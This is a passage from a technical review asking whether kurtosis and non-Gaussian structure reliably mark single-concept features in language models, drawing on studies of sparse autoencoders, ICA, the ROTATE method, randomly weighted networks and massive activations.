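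Using equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages doesn't remove the advantage of rare features. Suppose a feature fires for chess openings, which appear in 0.1% of passages, and its description is "games and sport", which fits 2%. The description is 20 times as broad as it should be, but it wrongly fits only 1.9% of the non-activating passages, so a reader who applied it without error would score 0.99. Suppose another feature fires in 20% of passages and its description fits 40%, including all those where the feature fires. This description is twice as broad as it should be, but it wrongly fits 25% of the non-activating passages, so the same reader would score 0.875.

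The research group EleutherAI argues that randomly chosen counterexamples are a weak test of a description's precision, and that they get weaker as features become sparser and more specific. Harder counterexamples, such as passages about other board games, would give a fairer comparison between rare and common features. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) instead adjusts the scores for frequency. Its features are either fully on or fully off, and the most frequent one is on for more than half of all tokens, so its excess kurtosis is close to the minimum of −2.

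Rare features also do better on a test that doesn't use written descriptions, at least in one model of protein structure. In an intruder test, a judge sees four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and tries to pick out the odd one. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an early experiment that failed because it used frequently firing features, almost none of which were clearly interpretable. The researchers then switched to features that fired less often. The link between frequency and interpretability may therefore not be just a product of how language models write and judge descriptions. But that link would not make kurtosis more useful than a simple count of firings.

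The intruder test would also be a better standard for judging kurtosis, because it can cover weak activations as well as strong ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) drew examples for each feature from every tenth of its activation range. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the lower tenths. Accuracy in those tenths should be lower for a feature that responds strongly to one concept and weakly to another.

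Two other results help interpret a correlation of 0.15 to 0.24. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.32 between automated scores and the "alignment score", another easily computed statistic, which would account for about 10% of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much the scores depend on the models that produce them. For the most important features in one Pythia model, the average score was 0.55 when one language model wrote the descriptions and another judged them, and 0.67 when the two swapped roles.

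The same paper tested excluding a model's few extremely large activations from the SAE. This raised the scores of the most important features on Pythia, GPT-2 and one Qwen model (to 0.73 and 0.74 in the example above), but lowered them on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Extreme activations raise kurtosis, and at least in the first group of models, they also seem to make features harder to explain.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

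Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, report the other result that researchers often connect with monosemanticity. They compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed to find which neurons reappeared across them. For each neuron in one model, they found the most closely correlated neuron in each of four others, using activations over 100 million tokens. They then averaged the four correlations and subtracted a baseline computed from randomly rotated neurons. They called a neuron "universal" if the result exceeded 0.5.

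In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as recurring. These neurons had very high skewness and kurtosis compared with others in the same layer. The rest usually had a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3 (an excess kurtosis of about 0), like a Gaussian.

Gurnee and colleagues measured kurtosis before the neuron's activation function, which suppresses negative inputs. The high kurtosis therefore cannot come from this thresholding, which can make even a Gaussian mixture heavy-tailed. Variation in the norm is also an unlikely cause, because it would have affected the other neurons in the layer too.

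The experiment by Gurnee and colleagues measured recurrence. They predicted from theory that high skewness and kurtosis are properties "we would expect of monosemantic neurons". They inspected many of the recurring neurons, wrote several hundred automated tests for them, and found that most had clear interpretations. Some fired for a particular word, some when the previous token contained a comma, and some for places in Canada or Japan. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, they found a neuron that fired most strongly on that letter and less strongly on tokens beginning with it.

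This is good evidence that many neurons with high kurtosis have a clear main meaning. It is weaker evidence that kurtosis identifies such neurons, because the researchers selected the neurons for recurrence. It is also unclear from the families they describe how many of the other neurons, which have nearly Gaussian distributions, would be interpretable if inspected the same way.

A neuron that recurs across models can also be polysemantic. Suppose two neurons in different models both fire at full strength for the same concept, and each also fires at 30% of full strength for an unrelated concept that the other neuron doesn't respond to. If each of the three concepts appears in 1% of inputs and they never overlap, the two neurons' activations have a correlation of 0.92. The correlation is high because, like kurtosis, it depends mostly on the largest activations.

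Gurnee and colleagues considered this possibility when they found that single models contained many near-duplicate neurons, including 105 that responded to the marker at the start of a text. One of their explanations was that the duplicates respond to the same common feature but to different sets of rarer ones. Another was that several neurons independently estimate the same feature. The neurons' weights were rarely close copies, which they took as support for both explanations.

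### Kurtosis over relevance values

*CRANE* estimates each neuron's contribution to the model's output, called its relevance, and selects neurons whose relevance values have high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others. The researchers set these neurons' outputs to zero in Llama 2 and measured how far the model's accuracy fell on English, Chinese and Vietnamese tests. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

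| Neurons silenced | Fall on English test (points) | Fall on Chinese test | Fall on Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| Selected for Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Random control for Chinese | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

Silencing the neurons selected for Vietnamese did the most damage in Vietnamese, but it also did considerable damage in English. The selection failed for Chinese. Silencing the "Chinese" neurons hurt Vietnamese more than twice as much as Chinese, and silencing random neurons hurt Chinese more than silencing the selected ones. The paper states that its method beat random selection in every language, but its summary score for Chinese is 0.08, against 0.15 for the random control.

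The researchers use kurtosis only to pick candidate neurons, and they treat the silencing experiment as the evidence of what those neurons do. Even if the experiment had fully succeeded, it would have shown only that the neurons matter to a language, which is a much broader category than most concepts.

### Kurtosis over vocabulary and neuron weights

Gurnee and colleagues also calculated vocabulary kurtosis, the kurtosis of a neuron's direct effects on token scores. High kurtosis with positive skewness marked "prediction neurons", which promote a small set of related tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. High kurtosis with negative skewness marked "suppression neurons", which suppress such a set. Prediction neurons became more common after the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. Avrahamy and colleagues later compared the vocabulary kurtosis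 of vectors already linked to concepts with that of random neurons.

*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* applies the same statistics to SAE features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Features with high kurtosis and a low standard deviation generally promoted a few specific tokens, and the most extreme ones promoted closing brackets or quotation marks. But some features with low kurtosis were also easy to understand, such as "partition features", which raised the scores of roughly half the vocabulary and lowered the rest, according to whether a token began with a space or a capital letter. The post does not say how many features fell into each class or where the boundaries between classes lie, so it provides no effect size.

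A feature that clearly divides the vocabulary into two groups can have low kurtosis. Of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, 33,135 begin with a space and 1,691 consist entirely of digits. A feature that raised every token beginning with a space by the same amount and left the others alone would have a vocabulary kurtosis of about −1.5. A feature that did the same for the digit tokens would have a vocabulary kurtosis of about 25. Each feature promotes exactly one category, and the values differ because the categories differ in size.

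Some researchers also compute the kurtosis of a feature's weights on the individual neurons of a layer. A high value means the feature depends on a few neurons much more than on the rest. In a layer of 512 neurons, a feature that used only one neuron would have the maximum excess kurtosis, about 507, but that neuron could itself be polysemantic, like the one Bricken and colleagues found.

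## Searching for directions with high kurtosis

Two methods from 2026 use non-Gaussianity to find new directions instead of scoring features already extracted. Liu and Han search the activations of a layer, and Avrahamy and colleagues search the weights of individual neurons. Both methods find many directions that people or language models can describe. Both papers also contain evidence on the separate question of whether a direction's kurtosis shows that it stands for a single concept.

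### How FastICA works

Liu and Han use FastICA, an algorithm for independent component analysis that Hyvärinen and Oja explain in detail. It first centres the data by subtracting the average activation vector, then whitens the data by transforming the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Every direction now has the same variance, so directions differ only in the shape of their response distributions. The algorithm then only has to find a rotation, which reduces the number of unknowns in a 768-dimensional layer from 589,824 to 294,528.

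To find one direction, FastICA starts with a random vector w of length 1 and repeatedly replaces it with

w⁺ = average of [x g(w·x)] − average of [g′(w·x)] × w

rescaled to length 1. Here x is a whitened activation vector, w·x is its position along w, and g is the derivative of the function G that the analyst chose to measure non-Gaussianity. The algorithm stops when the direction stops changing. To find further directions, it removes from each new vector any overlap with the earlier ones, or adjusts all the vectors together after every step.

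If G is the fourth power, the search is for directions with extreme kurtosis. Suppose the data are a mixture of independent sources, and w gives weight zᵢ to a source with excess kurtosis kᵢ. Apart from rescaling, each step changes that weight to kᵢzᵢ³. If two sources have equal kurtosis and a direction starts with 60% of its variance from the first, that share rises to 77% after one step, 97.5% after two and more than 99.99% after three.

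*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) proves that the direction with the most extreme kurtosis is a pure source, no matter how many sources are mixed.

Liu and Han use log cosh as G instead of maximising kurtosis itself. It is one of the functions that Hyvärinen and Oja recommend because outliers affect it less. A response 20 standard deviations from the mean counts 10,000 times as much towards kurtosis as one at two standard deviations, but only about 15 times as much towards the average of log cosh. FastICA looks for directions where this average is far from its value for a Gaussian, about 0.375. The average is about 0.10 for an on/off unit that fires on 1% of inputs and about 0.03 for one that fires on 0.1%. Kurtosis rises tenfold from the first unit to the second, but the squared distance from the Gaussian value rises by only about 50%.

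Switching from kurtosis to log cosh does not help with every common concept. The output of a perfect detector for something present in 21% of inputs has an excess kurtosis of zero and an average log cosh of 0.367, so it would be hard to distinguish from a Gaussian using FastICA with either measure.

### Non-Gaussian directions in three language models

Liu and Han applied the method to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million token positions for each layer. Standard FastICA often failed on these data. With the usual stopping rule, which requires every component to settle, it succeeded on only two of GPT-2's 12 layers. Dividing each activation vector by its norm raised that to eight, and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had settled raised it to ten. For the remaining layers, they used fewer components. Cunningham and colleagues used a standard implementation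 as their ICA baseline, which may have put ICA at a disadvantage in their comparison.

They then compared the kurtosis of three kinds of direction in each layer. Activations along random directions were close to Gaussian. Directions from publicly released SAEs had higher kurtosis, and the ICA directions had the highest. Because the activation vectors all had the same norm, variation in norm cannot explain the differences.

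The high kurtosis of the ICA directions mainly confirms that the search worked. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training does not use kurtosis, so it shows that two quite different methods both favour non-Gaussian directions. The methods do not find the same directions, though. For most ICA components, the closest SAE direction was only moderately similar, and some components had no close match. The SAE feature nearest to a component for the word "after" had a cosine similarity of 0.44 and was the most active feature on that component's top example. The feature nearest to a component for "water" had a similarity of 0.10 and was inactive.

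Liu and Han also tested the directions with SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. One of these, sparse probing, measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a category of text, such as world news, from the few features that best separate it from other categories. ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently better than principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variance. Non-Gaussianity is therefore better than variance for finding directions that carry usable information.

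A second test removes the features most associated with one category and checks whether classifiers for the other categories still work. ICA did better than the SAEs when the test removed a small or medium number of features, but the SAEs matched or beat it when the test removed many. Liu and Han caution against relying on this test alone because other research has found it sensitive to its settings. Neither test requires a feature to stand for one concept, since a direction that responded to both world news and recipes could still help separate world news from sport.

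### An audit of 150 components

The most direct evidence about what the components mean comes from people inspecting them. Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each model. For each component, an annotator read high-scoring examples, proposed a label, and wrote some prompts that should activate it and others that should not. The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. More than a third responded mainly to particular words, but others responded to sentence structure, a genre, or repetition of something from much earlier in the text.

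A second expert then tested the 127 confident labels with new pairs of prompts and judged 121 to be supported and six partly supported. In an example from the first round, a component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon in a team game, and 0.2 on a similarly worded sentence about leaving before dinner.

The component for "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298 and the one for gaming language has 31, so a confident label does not require an extreme value. A component in Gemma for phrases that date an event or a change has an excess kurtosis of only 1.2, and its label was also one of the 127. Sorting all 150 components by kurtosis gives the following table.

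| Excess kurtosis | Components | High-confidence labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 to 10 | 26 | 22 | 85% |
| 10 to 30 | 59 | 52 | 88% |
| 30 to 100 | 36 | 34 | 94% |
| Above 100 | 19 | 18 | 95% |

This relationship is stronger than the correlation Cunningham and colleagues found. In 83% of pairs, a component with a high-confidence label has a higher kurtosis than one with a low-confidence or unclear label. But almost all of this relationship comes from the ten components that are close to Gaussian. Among components with a kurtosis above 2, the figure is 59%, and only six of those components have low-confidence or unclear labels. A kurtosis near zero is therefore good evidence that an ICA component will be hard to label, but among clearly non-Gaussian components, a kurtosis of 200 is little better evidence of a high-confidence label than a kurtosis of 20.

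Some of the components with the highest kurtosis were still hard to interpret. One in Gemma, with a kurtosis of 75, responded to apostrophes in a pattern that the annotator could not work out. One in Qwen, with a kurtosis of 184, had only a tentative label, a memorised string in a piece of code. A ranking by kurtosis would put both well above gaming language.

Even the relationship at the bottom of the table may be partly due to how the annotators worked. Their annotation tool displayed each component's kurtosis next to its examples, so they knew which components were supposed to be unusual. A blind audit that mixed in random directions and SAE features would show how much of the success depends on non-Gaussianity.

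A confident label also doesn't establish that a component is monosemantic. The annotators labelled only the side of each component with the largest absolute score, and Liu and Han note that the two sides can have different meanings. Kurtosis combines both tails, so a component with large positive scores for one concept and large negative scores for another could have high kurtosis and a well-supported label for one side. The second expert's controls were usually close variants of the target text, such as the dinner sentence. They can show that a label is too broad, but they aren't designed to find an unrelated second concept on the same side.

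### Kurtosis and the length of context

Liu and Han also looked into why components with high kurtosis might be easier to explain. They measured how much preceding text a component needs to respond, which they call its effective receptive field.

For each component, they collected the examples that had the same sign as its best example and scored at least half as high. They then gave the model only the last token of each example, then the last two, and so on up to 11. For each example, they recorded the fewest tokens that put the component back among the 15 with the largest absolute scores, with the same sign, and they averaged these counts for each component. The average is 1 for the "after" component, because the word alone is enough, 3.2 for the gaming language component, and 8.6 for a component for text that refers back to one of two alternatives.

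Components with higher kurtosis needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Liu and Han suggest that this explains the link between kurtosis and automated interpretability scores. If a component responds to a particular word, that word appears in every top example, and a language model can easily describe the pattern. If it responds to something earlier in the document, a short excerpt may not include it. They present this as a correlation, not as proof of the cause.

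The result gives reason to doubt that kurtosis specifically measures monosemanticity. A component that tracks which of two alternatives a writer has returned to can stand for one thing just as a component for "after" does, but its kurtosis is 9.8, compared with 298 for the "after" component. Keeping only the components with the highest kurtosis would favour word detectors over more abstract features, and automated scores could also favour word detectors.

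Part of the correlation may come from the measurement. ICA gives all components the same variance, so components with high kurtosis tend to have larger peaks. If shortening the text halves every score, a component with a very large peak is more likely to stay in the top 15. In one of the paper's prompts, the component in fourteenth place had a score of about 2.

### Searching a neuron's weights

Avrahamy and colleagues look for non-Gaussian directions without running any text through the model. Their method, ROTATE, takes a neuron's weight vector w and looks for nearby vectors v whose projections onto the vocabulary, z = vU, have high kurtosis. It does this by minimising

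loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of z) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards high kurtosis, the rest penalises v for pointing away from the neuron, and λ sets the balance between them. With λ = 0.3, one of the values the researchers tried, raising the kurtosis from 10 to 100 offsets a fall of about 0.67 in cosine similarity.

ROTATE needs the penalty because it produces v by reflecting w, and a single reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length. Without the penalty, every neuron's search would cover the same set of directions, and the results would give no information about the neuron where the search started.

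The researchers call each vector that ROTATE finds a vocabulary channel. After finding one, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector. When the researchers ran 20 searches from different starting points without masking, most runs for the same neuron found much the same tokens. With masking, different starting points led to largely the same set of channels. For one neuron in Gemma 2 2B, the channels included one for "until" and one for "negative". That neuron fires positively on text about negation, such as comparison operators in code, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817".

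### Known concept vectors

ROTATE is motivated by a comparison with neurons that other researchers had already linked to concepts. In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) collected 285 "concept vectors" from Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. These are output weight vectors of neurons that promote words related to one subject, such as Harry Potter or the Olympic Games. Avrahamy and colleagues compared the vocabulary kurtosis of these vectors with that of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. The median concept vector was at the 90th percentile in Llama and the 95th in OLMo.

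How Hong and colleagues chose the vectors could explain part of this. They asked GPT-4 to rate how clearly the top 200 tokens in each candidate's vocabulary projection expressed a concept, then reviewed the best candidates by hand. Kurtosis is calculated from the same projection. A neuron that promotes a small group of tokens much more than the rest has high kurtosis, and its top tokens are also more likely to look coherent. A neuron that represented a concept without promoting an obvious set of words would not have entered the collection.

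Hong and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on the projection. They added random noise to each vector and asked the model questions about that vector's concept and about other concepts. They kept the vector only if the answers about its own concept changed substantially and the other answers stayed similar. This removed 19% of the vectors in Llama and 26% in OLMo. The test is good evidence that the remaining vectors matter to the model's knowledge of their concepts.

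The percentiles show that concept vectors tend to have high kurtosis, but a researcher who uses kurtosis to identify them needs to know what share of high-kurtosis neurons are concept vectors. The 105 concept vectors identified in Llama come from 16 layers with 11,008 neurons each. About 17,600 of those neurons are in the top 10% for kurtosis, and about half of the concept vectors are among them, making up 0.3% of that group. The same calculation gives 0.8% for OLMo. The true shares must be higher, since Hong and colleagues did not try to find every concept vector, but nobody has measured them.

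Avrahamy and colleagues also tracked vocabulary kurtosis through the training of OLMo 2 7B. The median started close to zero, rose sharply early in training, and ended highest in the middle and final layers. High values therefore result from training rather than from the model's random starting weights. The learned structure could still consist of single words, concepts or something else.

### Tests of the channels

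To test what the channels show about neurons, the researchers had a language model describe each channel from its top tokens and from text that activated it strongly. The search itself uses no text. They then applied two tests to the channels of 100 random neurons in each of four layers.

To test faithfulness, a language model wrote 40 sentences that matched a channel's description and 40 that did not. The channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the first group. To test completeness, a judge saw a text that had activated the neuron and five descriptions, one from the channel that best matched the text and four from other neurons. The score was how often the judge picked the channel's description. The researchers compared the results with those for the SAE features most closely aligned with each neuron, which were described in two ways.

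| | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, better SAE version | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, better SAE version | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Completeness, random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

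ROTATE did better than the SAE features in every layer, although it had up to 50 channels per neuron and the SAE method had 15 features. The results are clearly above chance, but more than half of the channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test, so many vectors with high kurtosis did not describe the neuron well. A failed channel could still stand for one concept that has little effect on the neuron, so the failures are evidence about relevance and not directly about monosemanticity.

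The researchers also removed individual channels from a neuron's weights. The neuron's activation then fell towards zero on texts that best matched the removed channel, but stayed close to its original level on texts that matched other channels. For output weights, they inserted the neuron's vector into a prompt that leads the model to verbalize the vector's content. Removing a channel cut the share of that channel's tokens in the output by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised that share by an average of 14% to 24%, with wide variation.

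These experiments support the claim that the channels are separate parts of the neuron's behaviour. But some of the effect follows from the method. The researchers assigned each text to the channel it aligned with best, and subtracting the best-aligned vector should usually reduce the response most.

The researchers also looked up where each channel's top 50 tokens ranked in the original neuron's projection. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the median of about 128,000 expected for randomly chosen tokens, and 97% of the tokens were outside the top 200. The researchers conclude that ROTATE finds tokens that a direct look at the neuron would miss. But because the median is so close to random, many of these tokens may have been introduced by the search and be ones that the neuron barely promotes.

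Descriptions built from the channels were most useful for moderately strong activations. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a judge preferred them to a leading set of activation-based descriptions in 63% to 69% of comparisons. A description based on the top few examples is most likely to miss a second concept in these texts.

### Glitch tokens and the geometry of the vocabulary

ROTATE also found directions with extreme kurtosis and no useful meaning. The search often ended at "glitch tokens", vocabulary entries that hardly appeared in the model's training data. *GlitchMiner* (2024) explains that models often fail even to repeat such tokens, and that earlier detection methods looked for their unusual norms or their tendency to cluster. Avrahamy and colleagues had to mask known glitch tokens before each search. They took their list from *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), which found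 such tokens in a wide range of models but acknowledges that its indicators are noisy and that its strict final check rejects some tokens that do cause errors.

A simplified vocabulary shows why the search tends to find them. Suppose a model has 256,000 tokens, each represented by a vector of the same length in a random direction in 2,304 dimensions. The table gives the vocabulary kurtosis of a vector v that points at one or more of these tokens, with some changes to the token vectors.

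| v points at | Excess kurtosis over the vocabulary |
|---|---|
| One token | about 20 |
| Twelve tokens whose vectors are at right angles | about 1.6 |
| Twelve tokens whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another | about 65 |
| One token whose vector is twice as long | about 309 |

The second and third rows suggest how a statistic that doesn't measure meaning can lead to concepts. Vocabulary kurtosis doesn't depend on which tokens get the high scores. However, a single direction can't give very high scores to an arbitrary dozen tokens. It can if the tokens have similar vectors, and language models tend to give related words similar vectors. The information about meaning comes from the matrix U, and maximising kurtosis is a way of finding the clusters in it.

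The last row shows the weakness of this approach. One meaningless token with a long vector scores far higher than a cluster of twelve related words. Glitch tokens can also cluster together, so a researcher looking only at kurtosis could mistake a direction that points at several of them for a concept.

Results from two other methods show that looking for extreme scores is not enough by itself. The first method repeatedly took each neuron's top 50 tokens as a channel and masked them. On 20 neurons in Gemma, it scored 0.10 for faithfulness and 0.04 for completeness, both below chance. The second method, FastICA, this time with kurtosis as its measure, scored 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.18 for completeness, no better than chance.

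The FastICA result is compatible with Liu and Han's. Liu and Han applied ICA to a million activations per layer, while Avrahamy and colleagues applied it to the vectors of the tokens most and least similar to one neuron. Both groups looked for non-Gaussian directions, but the choice of data and constraints determined whether ICA succeeded.

### A search signal and a score

High kurtosis can help researchers find a direction but can be unreliable for judging whether that direction stands for one concept. Suppose two independent on/off sources are present in 1% and 10% of inputs, with excess kurtoses of 95 and 5.1. A direction in which both sources contribute equal variance has an excess kurtosis of about 25. Ranking the three directions by kurtosis would place this mixture well above the direction that detects only the more common source.

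A search can still find both sources because each is a local peak in kurtosis. A small turn away from the common source lowers kurtosis, even though a larger turn raises it. A source can be identified because all the neighbouring directions have lower kurtosis, while the height of its peak depends on how common it is. The common source's peak is narrow, so climbing from a direction that takes more than about 5% of its variance from the rare source leads to the rare source instead. FastICA can find the common source later because it requires each new direction to be uncorrelated with those it has already found.

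This argument applies to data that fit the ICA model, which data from language models probably do not. Even when the data fit, the search returns whatever sources are present. Hyvärinen and Oja describe an experiment in which a helmet with 122 sensors recorded the magnetic fields of a person's brain. The non-Gaussian components included signals from biting muscles, the heartbeat, eye blinks and a digital watch that the researchers had placed a metre from the helmet. ICA separated these signals, but the researchers identified them from what they knew about the body and the room.

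## Heavy tails without a concept, and concepts without heavy tails

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so its features show how high an interpretability score can be without any learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on such networks and scored the features the same way as features from a working language model.

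### Autoencoders trained on random networks

The researchers used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each. An embedding is the vector that represents a token when it enters the model.

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | Used the weights from before the first training step |
| Randomised, with embeddings | Replaced all weights with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance |
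| Randomised, without embeddings | Did the same but kept the trained embeddings |
| Control | Kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared |

For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features. It then read passages with some tokens highlighted and used the description to judge whether the feature fired on those tokens. In the largest model, the trained and randomised versions had similar scores, while the control was close to chance. The randomised versions did worse in the smallest models.

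A network with random weights can produce describable features because each token still enters it as the same vector every time, so an SAE can learn a feature for a particular word. The control removes that consistency, and its scores collapse. A feature from a random network can respond to one word across several meanings. One feature from an untrained model fired on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. In a model with all its weights randomised, a feature for "Christian" fired on both church leaders and the middle name of Hans Christian Andersen.

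Heap and colleagues do not report kurtosis, and they show activation patterns only for a few example features. But their SAEs activate exactly 32 features on each token, and the SAE for the largest model has 262,144 features, so the average feature fires on about 0.012% of tokens. An on/off feature with that frequency has an excess kurtosis of about 8,190. These figures are the same for all five versions, including the control, whose feature descriptions predicted almost nothing. Individual features fire at different rates and strengths, so the distribution of kurtosis across features could still differ between versions.

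These results weaken the evidence from any correlation with automated scores, including the 0.15 to 0.24 that Cunningham and colleagues found for kurtosis. A feature for a rare word has high kurtosis and is easy to describe, even in a network that has learned nothing. Part of the correlation could therefore come from the uneven frequencies of words in text. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation in a random network, which would show how large that part is.

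Wrong descriptions can also score highly. In the trained model, a feature fired on the fragment "Kre" in names such as Kreikas and Kreber. Its description, which was about words starting with "Re" that indicate repetition or return, scored 0.96 out of 1.

Token entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens, did differ between the trained and randomised models. It rose from early to late layers in the trained models but tended to stay lower in the randomised ones. The trained models also had some features that responded to many different tokens and still scored well.

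### Sparseness built in by training

An SAE's training method limits how many features can be active at once, so most features must be inactive on most tokens. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares three kinds of SAE with an average of 32 active features per token. The median feature fired on 0.24% of tokens in one kind, 0.43% in another and 1.10% in the third. If features were simply on or off, these rates would give excess kurtoses of about 412, 228 and 86. The choice of training method can therefore change a typical feature's kurtosis almost fivefold.

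Imposing sparseness doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, each present in 0.625% of samples. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. One design recovered 99.9% of the known features. Another found a close match for only three of the 3,200, although it reconstructed about 67% of the variance. Average sparseness would not distinguish these two SAEs, because the average feature in both fires on 0.625% of samples. An on/off feature with that firing rate has an excess kurtosis of 155.

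When the known features differed in frequency, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones. The best design found 43% of the features, and the other three found 7% to 9%. In data like these, a researcher who kept only the SAE features with the highest kurtosis might discard the ones most likely to be real.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, the direction that activates each feature was random, and the SAE could learn only each feature's threshold and what it added to the reconstruction. These features are thresholded mixtures, like those in the neural recordings. The SAE had 73,728 features with about 160 active per token, so an on/off feature active at the average rate would have an excess kurtosis of about 456. Only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing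 gets 0.5, so most of these sparse features were hard to describe accurately.

Another version did much better, with an average score of 0.88 compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. It started each feature's output direction at random and required it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that starting point. This leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction can meet the requirement and still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with any target at right angles to its starting point. The result is therefore better evidence that the scores are insensitive to the quality of an SAE than that random directions are interpretable.

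### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks

Language models also have heavy-tailed activations that can be found without an SAE. An outlier dimension is a channel (one coordinate of the residual stream) with far larger values than the other channels. A massive activation is an extreme value that appears in a few channels on a few tokens. Those tokens are often attention sinks, which means that other tokens attend to them heavily regardless of what the sink tokens mean.

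Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found that attention sinks and outlier activations have separate causes. They traced the sinks to the attention formula, which in most models makes each attention head distribute weights that add up to 1 over the current and earlier tokens, even when none of them is relevant. The first token receives the excess weight because it is the only one available from every position. When the researchers changed the formula so that the weights could add up to less than 1, the first token stopped dominating attention, but the outlier activations persisted.

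Kaul and colleagues attributed the outlier activations mainly to Adam, the usual algorithm for updating a model's weights. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, had already provisionally blamed Adam for giving individual channels a special role. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so its results depend on the coordinates in which the weights are written. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that rotating the coordinates before training and rotating them back afterwards doesn't change the resulting model under plain gradient descent, but does under Adam. Kaul and colleagues had Adam do its scaling in randomly rotated coordinates.

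The table gives their results for a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Kurtosis here is 3 for a Gaussian, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Change | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 514.9 | 141.5 | 22.9 |
| Attention formula | 175.4 | 144.2 | 22.7 |
| Rotated Adam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 22.8 |

In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together lowered kurtosis from 1,656.5 to 3.1 at the first token and from 351.9 to 3.0 elsewhere. Perplexity barely changed, so heavy tails were not necessary for the model to predict text well. A redesigned model in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) also matched the loss of a standard one, with kurtosis up to orders of magnitude lower in some activations. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports that replacing Adam with an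 algorithm called Muon lowered activation kurtosis on four benchmarks, although the models' weights were nearly identical.

These figures are population kurtosis, measured across the channels at one token. An outlier dimension that is equally large on every token therefore raises them, like the neuron that fired at 100 spikes per second to every picture. The figures also depend on the choice of coordinates. Kaul and colleagues show that a rotation, which loses no information, can spread one dominant channel evenly over all the others and bring kurtosis down to 3.

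Massive activations can also raise lifetime kurtosis, because they occur on few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of seven models at the start of a text. More than 98% produced massive activations there, and the main exceptions were rare characters that the models had hardly seen in training. At later positions, tokens rarely produced massive activations, so position matters far more than meaning. Full stops and newlines can also produce them later in a text, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) identifies commas and words such as "the" and "of" as further attention sinks.

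The mechanism also has little to do with meaning. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same transformation to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a direction that one of the next blocks greatly amplifies. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the large values persist until a late block cancels them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single channel in the amplifying block's input controls whether the large values appear.

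A channel that is on at the first of every 1,024 tokens and off at the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 1,019, though it records only the start of a text. That could be called a concept, but the first token can also give a random direction a heavy tail. If ordinary tokens have Gaussian projections onto such a direction and the first token lies 100 standard deviations from their mean, the excess kurtosis is about 838.

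The size of these activations also depends on training choices. In 7-billion-parameter models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained from scratch, the largest activation was 3,818 with standard settings and 12,275 without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Changing where the model normalises its activations reduced the largest activation to 92, with slightly better perplexity than the standard model.

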